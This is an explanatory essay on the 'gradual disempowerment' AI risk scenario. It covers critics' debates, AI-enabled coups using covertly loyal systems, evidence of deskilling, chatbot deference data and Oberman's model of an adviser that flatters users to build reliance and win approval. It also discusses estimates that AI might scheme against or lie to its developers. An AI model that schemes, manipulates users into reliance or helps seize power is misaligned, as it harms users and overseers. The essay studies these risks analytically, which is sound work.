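An owner's wishes can also conflict. She may want to live a long time, keep her religion, avoid upsetting her colleagues and not think about certain subjects. An AI that follows her immediate wishes may lead to an outcome she would hate, and Byrnes argued that her unhappiness would not prove that it had disobeyed her. To prevent that outcome, its designers would have to favour some of her wishes over others, which means steering her. Kulveit thought that an AI trying to work out what a person with conflicting values would want on reflection could reach almost any conclusion, including very bad ones.

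One reply was that people who ignore good advice would lose influence to people who take it. If only 1% of people listened, human control might shrink a great deal, but it would not disappear. Byrnes thought this argument held for investing but failed for treaties. If half the leaders in a race let their AIs negotiate an end to it and the other half refuse, the race continues.

Duvenaud partly conceded Greenblatt's point, agreeing that AI systems which served a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them. He was unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In an arms race between small states, very capable AI diplomats might negotiate a way out. They might also compete in making irrevocable threats, while the weaker side refused a complicated deal for fear that it hid a trap. Duvenaud had compared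 humanity to monkeys in a forest beside a city, and he extended the comparison by giving some of the monkeys loyal human lawyers. The lawyers would argue honestly for their clients, but could not create wealth as freely as people who worked for themselves. Even monkeys with investments might eventually have to sell the forest and then go broke paying rent.

Duvenaud was commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's long review of the paper. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the paper's case was even stronger than presented. He called solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse "Phase 1", and argued that humanity could succeed at both and still lose in "Phase 2". If everyone had a superhuman AI that obeyed only its user, he thought, people who kept making their own decisions would lose to those who let the AI decide, until people no longer made any decisions that mattered. A reader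 disagreed, saying that an AI that truly accepted correction would be more like an artificial leg, which extends what its wearer can do, than a separate agent.

Mowshowitz suggested asking an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment, but he did not want to rely on this because people might first take irreversible steps, such as releasing very capable systems to everyone. Kulveit made a related objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), arguing that by the time superhuman AI exists, weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that build it and made them less dependent on people. Assuming that the superhuman AI's master will be "you, personally" means assuming that individuals have somehow already gained much of the power that states and companies now hold.

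In the same essay, Kulveit wrote that some readers responded to each part of the argument by assuming that another part of society would cope, while others' attention drifted to more familiar kinds of AI risk. He thought that careers and funding encouraged this. A commenter replied that most people simply found the idea unlikely after hearing a short summary. Even if Kulveit is right about why people look away, his explanation is not evidence for the scenario.

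### The missing story

The most careful reply to the paper came from the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger. He accepted that society serves people partly because it runs on their work, but named three properties of today's world that he expected to last and that would block most of the scenario:

- AI is honest enough that developers can prevent outrageous lying and faked measurements if they want to.
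- AI does not get strong rights, especially the right to own property, until people are confident that it shares their values.
- No global war starts that looks worth fighting even at the risk of destroying humanity.

He was least sure about the first. He put the chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against its developers at perhaps 20%, and the chance of serious lying without scheming at about another 10%. He argued that if all three held, owners would know what their AI was doing and could replace it, and politicians could stop anything obviously terrible. He agreed that if one failed, the feedback the paper describes would make it hard to restore.

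Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's two lead authors, thought that people could become seriously disempowered without any of the three properties failing completely. Companies do a lot of harm through ruthless optimisation or misleading facts, without telling outright lies. His argument did not depend on war either, though fear of war could push countries into bad choices. He expected the second property to weaken first. AI might never have the legal right to own anything, but competition would reward people who let it make decisions, and they would struggle to supervise the results. He said that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that politicians already tolerate some terrible conditions because of the pressures on them.

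Roger was not convinced that this would leave AI in charge, since shareholders who know little about their companies still receive the profits. He asked for a simple story in which every step was plausible and power ended up with machines whose values no human shared, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. He wanted to know, for example, what would stop a candidate from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods. Douglas had described believable pressures, but Roger wanted a sequence of events. Christiano had asked Critch for the same thing in 2021. The request is fair, because pressure to delegate explains why people would lose influence but doesn't show that no other people would gain it.

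### Whether a few people would gain what the rest lose

Several critics think power concentration is the more likely result. Greenblatt came close to this view when he noted that feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output, so a few people who controlled the AI could easily afford to keep everyone else alive. A commenter concluded that most humans would lose control but some would keep it. Greenblatt had already said that his argument should not reassure an ordinary person.

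In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, mainly objected that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in a few people's hands. He had not come across a version that avoided both and was as plausible as a takeover by AI or a coup that used it. He therefore saw gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two dangers rather than as a separate one. He was interested in one exception, an AI aligned well enough not to seek power but not well enough to stop people from gradually losing influence, as in the half of Christiano's 2019 essay about slow failure.

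Krueger thought Davidson's standard was too strict, since a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup. He also described how powerful people might eventually lose out. A leader could accept a bargain that made her rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to her AI. Each leader who accepted would gain an immediate advantage, so the others would feel pressure to do the same.

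In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group might use AI to seize a state. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, the group would no longer need people who could refuse to take part. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly made them loyal to a person or group, or if only a few people have access to the most capable models.

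| | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Many people delegate for ordinary reasons, and nobody intends the overall result | A small group deliberately uses AI to take power |
| Who loses | Eventually everyone, including owners and leaders | Everyone outside the group |
| Main remedies | Track human influence, limit what people delegate, and cooperate to reduce competition | Build AI that refuses to help with coups, audit it for hidden loyalties, and share access to it |

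Gradual disempowerment and coups both come from a loss of leverage, because institutions or plotters no longer need other people's consent. Kulveit thinks the gradual process makes coups more likely.

The remedies can work against each other, though. Kulveit presented Davidson with two options for the American government's AI. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expected both officials and citizens to resist. If it serves the state in general, a dictatorship is less likely, but officials may end up approving whatever the AI proposes, with no human really in charge. Davidson asked why those officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, or why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's duty to protect its people. The answer depends on whether officials would still have the authority to change the AI's goals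 without its help.

### Evidence that would settle it

Much of the dispute could depend on how much human control holds companies back. If companies that keep people in charge fall behind once and then grow as fast as their rivals, Greenblatt and Christiano are probably right. If they lose ground every year, Krueger's and Critch's worry becomes much stronger. Researchers could start to measure this by comparing similar organisations that do and do not require human approval. The results would be most informative once AI was good enough that organisations could realistically do without human approval, but by then rivals might already have stopped requiring it.

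Duvenaud's question about collective problems is easier to test early. Researchers could give AI negotiators a shared danger and clients with conflicting interests, then see whether more capable negotiators reach agreements that hold. Repeated failure would weaken Shulman's and Kosoy's hopes, though success in a simulation would not guarantee success between armed states.

To distinguish power concentration from gradual disempowerment, it would help to look at what happens when a leader gives an order against her institution's interests. If a chief executive tells the company's AI to accept lower profits for the public good, and the company complies and keeps her, a human still holds the power. If investors replace her with someone who will reverse the order, it matters whether the investors made that choice themselves. If AI managers cast the investors' votes under instructions nobody has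 revisited for years, humans may already have lost power even though they still own every share.

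## What the shift from skill to leverage gains and loses

An investor who has let AI managers cast her votes for years may want to vote for herself again, and how well she does it will depend on how much she still understands about the company. Russell would have started with that loss of understanding, but it has only a small place in the 2025 argument. In the abstract of their conference version, Kulveit and colleagues write about human labour, cognition, participation and influence, and do not mention skill, education or enfeeblement. None of their six claims requires anyone to become less able.

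### Giving up on training early

They discuss skill mainly as part of the loop of anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over.

Suppose, with invented figures, that training a medical specialist costs 300,000 and adds 30,000 a year to the value of her work. Over a 30-year career, the training brings in 900,000. If she and her employer expect AI to do the job in eight years, it brings in 240,000, less than it cost, and neither of them will pay for it. Eight years later, specialists are scarce and expensive whether or not the forecast was right. A hospital that cannot fill its posts may accept software it would have rejected if it had good candidates. Its payments then help improve the software, and the next students have even less reason to train.

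Armstrong and Shah (2026) recall in *Humans in the Loop* that Geoffrey Hinton once urged medical schools to stop training radiologists because AI would soon do their work. The schools kept training them, and hospitals still employ radiologists. If the schools had taken his advice, hospitals would have run short of radiologists and bought whatever software could fill the gap, and his forecast would have looked correct.

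Duvenaud expects investors in capital markets to make the same calculation about people in general. He told 80,000 Hours that investors would ask why they were paying for "this stream of human capital" when a fully automated alternative promised better returns.

Russell's students give up learning when machines can already do the work. In anticipatory disinvestment, people stop training before that point, which could bring the loss of skill forward by years. For a while, this would help the few people who did train, because employers would find them hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues care about this disinvestment because it speeds up the switch to AI. In their account, the decline in skill is one of several causes of lost influence, and the others (cheap copying, competition, obedient machines) would still operate if people stayed as able as they are now.

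### Skilled people whom nobody needs

The leverage account captures losses that happen without any loss of skill, as London's taxi drivers show. They usually spend three or four years memorising thousands of streets to get a licence, but satellite navigation let minicab drivers without that training find their way nearly as well. When taxi drivers blocked roads in June 2014 to protest against the ride-hailing company Uber, they also advertised it, and Uber reported 850% more new sign-ups than a week earlier. Someone looking only for enfeeblement would have found nothing wrong, since the taxi drivers knew London as well as ever. They lost leverage to other drivers rather than to machines, but the loss would have been the same if the cars had driven themselves.

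More training would not have restored their position. A driver who learned twice as many streets would have gained little, because passengers could get most of that benefit from a phone. Training increases people's leverage only if it lets them offer something that employers or customers cannot buy from a machine at a similar price. There may also be too few such skills for everyone. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse because people crowd into the shrinking set of tasks that machines cannot do. Retraining might help one worker move into those tasks before others, but it would not create more of them.

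The leverage account also helps separate harmful losses of skill from harmless ones. People have given up many skills without losing control of anything, and a general worry about dependence on machines gives no clear way to tell which ones matter. *Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study of chatbot conversations, uses the example of sailors who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. On its account, deskilling disempowers people only if they needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Kulveit and colleagues would instead ask whether anyone had to listen to the sailors because they could navigate.

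Finally, the leverage account changes who has to act. A person who worries about enfeeblement can practise mental arithmetic or write her own letters, but she cannot by herself make a tax office need her cooperation or stop an airline from replacing its staff. Ministries, companies and legislatures make those decisions.

### Authority without understanding

An institution may need people's approval and still do as it likes, if those people cannot judge what they are approving. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system with faults that could show money as missing when it was not. Judges, magistrates and juries had ample leverage, since nobody could be convicted without them. But English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them a reason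 to doubt it, and the Post Office kept evidence of the faults from the defendants. The judges had authority over a system that had become too complicated for them to question, but they had not lost a skill, since few of them had ever been able to assess software.

A person's leverage is a poor measure of how well they oversee a system. Suppose the law requires a person to approve each of 1,000 decisions that an AI system makes about welfare payments, and 20 of the decisions are wrong. A reviewer who knows the work catches 15 of them, so 5 wrong decisions go through. A reviewer who has lost that skill catches 2, so 18 go through. Both reviewers have the same leverage over the office because it needs their signatures equally, but only the first gives applicants much protection against wrong decisions.

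The job of reviewing AI may itself make reviewers worse at it. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills supervisors need. This is a serious gap in Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument on its own terms. They hope people will make up for lost leverage through deliberate steering, such as votes and regulation, which is the kind of influence that depends most on understanding.

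Skill also matters when machines stop. In March 2019, criminals locked the computer systems of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Some of its plants went back to running production by hand, and long-retired workers returned to help. Hydro had managed without those retirees for years, so they had no leverage over it the day before the attack. But their knowledge was still valuable, and Hydro needed it during the few weeks of disruption that followed.

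A skill that no employer needs now can therefore still give workers leverage if the machines fail. In the arithmetic of the first section, a broken machine has an unlimited price, so what an employer loses by doing without workers again depends on what they can produce. If they can no longer produce much, they will have little to bargain with even when nothing can replace them. The leverage account focuses on today's machine price, so it tends to undervalue skills that would matter only in an emergency.

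Some people would also regret the loss of competence even if it never weakened them. If every citizen had an AI representative that bargained so well that no government or company could safely ignore her, she would have plenty of influence. But if she could no longer cook, argue a case or follow a map, Forster's hero Kuno would still find her life diminished. The definition in *Who's in Charge?* could partly cover this case, because a woman who values being able to find her own way acts against her values if she lets that ability go. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument does not cover it, because it concerns whether humanity can direct resources to its own ends. People who value competence only for what it achieves will not see this as a gap.

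The shift also obscures who is worse off. Kulveit and colleagues usually write about humanity, or human influence as a whole, but people have never held equal shares of it. A software engineer had far more leverage in 2020 than a cleaner, and some people who live on family support or disability payments have had almost none for most of their lives. Taxi drivers' losses were partly gains for Uber's shareholders and for passengers who paid less. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* separates problems that the word "humanity" can blur together. Individuals may lose the ability to run their own lives, some people may impose their will on others, humanity as a whole may lose the ability to steer, and culture may drift away from its human origins. The second problem, power concentration, can get worse while the total amount of human influence stays the same.

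Writing about enfeeblement has a similar weakness, because Russell also worries about civilisation as a whole. But researchers can test each person's skill and see whose has declined, whereas measures of leverage usually describe a whole workforce or country.

### Doctors who went back to working alone

The clearest clinical evidence of skill loss comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres began using AI that highlights suspicious spots at the end of 2021, and after that the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

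Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The comparison was observational, and something other than AI may explain part of the fall. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired in the second. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The study was also too short to show whether the doctors would regain their skill with practice.

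With AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was about 3 points higher than the rate for unaided doctors in the same period, but about 3 points lower than the rate at the same centres before they had AI. A manager who looked only at the later period would conclude that AI had improved detection.

| Examinations | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, without AI | 28.4% |
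| After AI arrived, without AI | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 25.3% |

If the fall was real, it shows how a loss of skill could contribute to a loss of leverage. The software looks more useful because the doctors have become worse, even if it has not improved. A hospital that cancelled its subscription would now be left with less skilled doctors than it had at the start, which strengthens the supplier's position. The doctors have kept much of their own leverage because somebody still has to guide the instrument, but they would find it harder to argue that patients need an experienced eye.

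### Workers who became supervisors

Outside medicine, the evidence on skill is more mixed. A research group led by Armstrong and Shah at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and property. The group interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

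The companies mostly used generative AI to speed up simple tasks that were piling up, to predict what experts from other departments would say, and to help novices work as if they had more experience. In each case, people spent less time doing the work and more time supervising it. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare these staff to machinists who went from running mills by hand to watching mills follow a computer program.

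They did not find a consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some uses of AI reduced the expertise a task needed, while others required the supervising human to have at least as much expertise as before. They conclude that employers, and even the designers of the tools, have a lot of freedom to decide which happens.

Their examples from older industries show how different supervision jobs can be. People generally regard operating a nuclear plant or an aerospace system as interesting and well-paid, if intense. Jobs watching over automated factory equipment often pay less and are harder to fill. On the leverage account, one reason may be that a nuclear operator who walks out or makes a mistake could cost the owner an enormous amount, and the law restricts who can do the job. Moving from doing work to supervising it weakens workers when the employer could cheaply replace them or drop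 the supervision.

The MIT group studied large employers at an early stage and did not test anyone's skill or bargaining power, so its findings cannot show that staff became less able or less influential. They do count against the idea that skill must fall wherever AI spreads, and so against treating enfeeblement as the inevitable first step.

### Deference in chatbot conversations

People can also hand over their judgement without losing their skills or jobs. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic studied this in *Who's in Charge?* with Douglas and Duvenaud, who had both worked on the 2025 paper. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify and summarise the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to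 "severe".

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting the economy first when she would normally put nature first. Or she might understand the issue but let the chatbot write a public comment that misstates her view. She could have written the comment herself, so her abilities have not changed.

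The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or does afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of harm was rarer but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

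About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm. Software development, which made up about 40% of use and is the work AI is changing fastest, was among the least affected subjects, with a rate below 1%.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found evidence of people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of people taking actions they later disowned in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot wrote, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because they include only people who returned to the conversation and said what had gone wrong.

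The ratings are approximate. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone became more deferential over time.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. New models came out at about that time, but different people may also have started giving ratings, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. People apparently like deferring to a chatbot until they see the results. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, but their ratings were well below average when they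 had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it.

*Who's in Charge?* connects this to the 2025 argument through a step that Kulveit and colleagues mostly skipped. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If members of those teams let the AI's judgements replace their own, and the teams win anyway because they are faster, economic and cultural work could drift away from human values while people still had the jobs. Workers would keep their leverage but use it to act on judgements that were not their own. Sharma and his co-authors add that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without this drift, and that it would be more permanent because people would have fewer ways to act on society. Their data come from private conversations and cannot show that the drift is happening in firms or governments.

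### An adviser that gains from being trusted

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models mathematically how deference might build up. The AI in his model can only give advice, and the person is always free to ignore it. Oberman argues that the freedom to ignore one piece of advice does not protect someone over a long relationship, although many researchers have thought advice-only systems fairly safe.

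In each round, the person either does what the adviser recommends or does what she would have done anyway. Her *reliance* is the chance that she follows the advice. Some messages build reliance, by flattering her for example, and reliance fades when the adviser stops sending them. The rule is

new reliance = (1 − *δ*) × old reliance + *η* × (1 − old reliance),

where *η* is how strongly a message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose *η* is 0.01, reliance starts at zero, and nothing fades. After 15 such messages, she follows the advice 14% of the time. After 69 messages the figure is 50%, and after 230 it is 90%. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.01, it levels off at 50%.

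The adviser in the model earns approval, like a chatbot trained on user ratings. People who already rely on it question it less and rate it more highly. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance and so raises approval later. In Oberman's worked example, the second kind of answer lowers approval by 0.1 points now and raises it by 0.01 points in every later round, with each round counting for 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, an adviser that builds reliance in the first round regains only 0.097 points over the remaining 14, so it does better by giving the most helpful answer. In a 16-round session, it regains 0.102 points, so building reliance is the better choice.

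The same adviser, with the same rewards, therefore behaves well in short sessions and badly in slightly longer ones. A developer who tested it only in short conversations would miss the problem. Oberman examined two protections. One is a fixed limit on the advice's influence, which also limits how much control the person can lose from then on. The other is wiping the adviser's memory often enough to remove the incentive to build reliance, but this also removes the continuity that makes a long relationship useful. Neither protection reverses decisions that the person has already made on bad advice.

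The finding that users approve of conversations with disempowering potential fits the model's main assumption but does not test the model. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and see whether they overrule the advice less often, even when it is wrong.

Oberman says his model gives explicit dynamics to the core loop Kulveit and colleagues described, but it covers a different loss. It has one person and one adviser, with no company or government that might stop needing her. Politicians would still want her vote even if she followed the adviser 90% of the time, so she would keep her leverage and the adviser would decide how she used it. The model also leaves out the loss of skill. Oberman's example is a driver who stops checking the directions and a year later cannot reconstruct the route. He notes that a memory wipe would reset her reliance without restoring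 her ability. He also doubts that the limit on influence would hold across a society, because the people enforcing it would also take advice from AI.

### What to measure

Each account leads to different measurements. Someone worried about enfeeblement would test people without their tools, as the Polish researchers in effect did. Kulveit and colleagues suggest following institutions. In the economy, they would track the labour share, how much money goes to AI compared with people, and AI's part in major company decisions. They would also track how much of the culture people consume comes from AI, the state's use of AI in making policy and law, and how complex the laws have become.

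| Measure | Problem it could reveal | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of people working without AI | Falling skill | Skilled people whom nobody needs |
| Labour share | Workers receiving less of national income | Comfortable workers whose employers could now replace them |
| Spending on AI compared with people | Institutions switching to machines | A small amount of AI spending that controls large decisions |
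| AI's part in company decisions | Managers handing over authority | Managers who officially decide but approve whatever the AI proposes |
| Complexity of laws | Rules that citizens cannot follow | Simple rules that serve only a few people |

Of the measures in this table, legal complexity comes closest to joining the two accounts. Whether a law is too complex depends on what its readers can understand, so the problem grows if laws become longer or readers become less able. It would help to measure both the length of laws and the ability of readers. If citizens understood their tax bills fully with AI and not at all without it, officials would also need to know which level of understanding to worry about.

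A more direct approach would be to ask what happens when one side stops. An organisation could hold a drill to see how much of its work continued without AI, and estimate how much would continue without its staff, perhaps from what happened during strikes or holidays. The invented figures below show very different results for four hospitals.

| Hospital | Work that continues if the AI stops | Work that continues if the staff stop |
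|---|---|---|
| Staff skilled and needed | 95% | 5% |
| Staff skilled but not needed | 95% | 90% |
| Staff enfeebled but needed | 20% | 5% |
| Staff enfeebled and not needed | 20% | 90% |

The first column shows how well people could recover from a failure, and the second shows how much leverage they have. In the second hospital, the staff would do very well on tests of skill until they lost their jobs. In the third, the labour share would look healthy, but the hospital would be in serious trouble if the software failed. The last hospital is the worst for its staff. It is also the least safe for patients, because nobody there could take over from the software.

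### Practice, taxes and representatives

The usual remedy for fading skill is practice. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it was concerned that autopilots were eroding their skills. Armstrong and Shah recommend something similar for office work, with training that develops judgement and expertise, jobs that let people learn and move up, and tools that keep workers aware of what the system is doing.

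Doctors who practise without AI to maintain their skills may miss more disease while they do so. At the Polish centres in the later period, doctors without AI found adenomas in about 3 fewer patients per 100 than doctors with it. If every doctor did a tenth of her examinations unaided, a centre that saw 10,000 patients a year would do 1,000 without AI and might miss adenomas in about 30 more patients. That might still be worthwhile if unaided doctors came to perform as well as they once did, and practice on simulators or recordings would put no patients at risk. But a company that pays for practice has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and it benefits only when something goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition explains why firms may stop practising if the decision is left to them.

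*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes institutional remedies, including laws that require human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI may do by itself in some areas, and taxes on AI revenue. It also suggests limits on AI owning property, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI *delegates*, systems that would represent people's interests faster than any human could. As EconoTimes points out, the paper accepts that such measures could sacrifice some of AI's benefits and that people would try to get round them. It also expects them to work less well without broad adoption and international coordination, and it leaves open how far disempowerment should go before anyone acts.

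The 2025 argument understates how much these remedies depend on skill. An oversight law does little if the overseer, like the second welfare reviewer, approves nearly everything. AI delegates raise the same difficulty, because a citizen has to be able to tell whether her delegate is representing her or gradually persuading her, which is the situation Oberman models. A delegate she never corrects would preserve her influence only if it was right about what she wanted. Requiring her to review its decisions would protect her better, especially if she knew something about the subject.

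Taxes could support both kinds of remedy. A government that taxed AI revenue could pay for training that students and employers no longer think worthwhile, much as governments fund reserve forces and emergency stockpiles they hope not to use. The country would keep people who could run hospitals, courts and power stations if AI failed. Their skill would not give them much leverage in an ordinary year, so the training would not replace votes, ownership or limits on automation. But it would give officials a reason to keep people doing some of the real work, since they would lose their skills without practice.

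### Reliance and influence in the October 2026 press

Gradual disempowerment reached a wider public in October 2026. On 19 October, CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026), a long article that began with the new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The next day, Landymore (2026) summarised it for the website Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* and largely merged the two ideas.

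Landymore begins with students who use ChatGPT for homework and programmers who ask Claude for code. He says this growing reliance may lead people to hand over control until they become "empty, waiting vessels" for a machine's decisions, which he calls gradual disempowerment. He mentions hikers stranded on a mountain after following AI's directions and researchers' reports of "cognitive surrender" among students. He treats the replacement of workers by cheaper AI as a "more extreme" version of the same trend.

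An EconoTimes article, also published on 20 October, described the 2025 paper as an argument about bargaining power and citizens' influence, and as a scenario without a probability or a date. It reported the MIT findings separately, as narrower evidence about work.

Specialist readers can blur the difference too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, describes the 2025 paper as being about influence that people may lose "through increased AI dependence". The confusion is easy because "dependence" can mean people's dependence on AI or institutions' dependence on people. Landymore is mostly concerned that people are coming to depend more on AI, while Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned that institutions are coming to depend less on people.

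Someone who has read only about empty vessels may decide to protect herself by using AI less. The Polish study gives her some reason to think that could keep her mind sharp, but it would not stop her employer from replacing her or make her government need her taxes. London's taxi drivers did not rely on satellite navigation, and they still lost their advantage when other drivers started using it.
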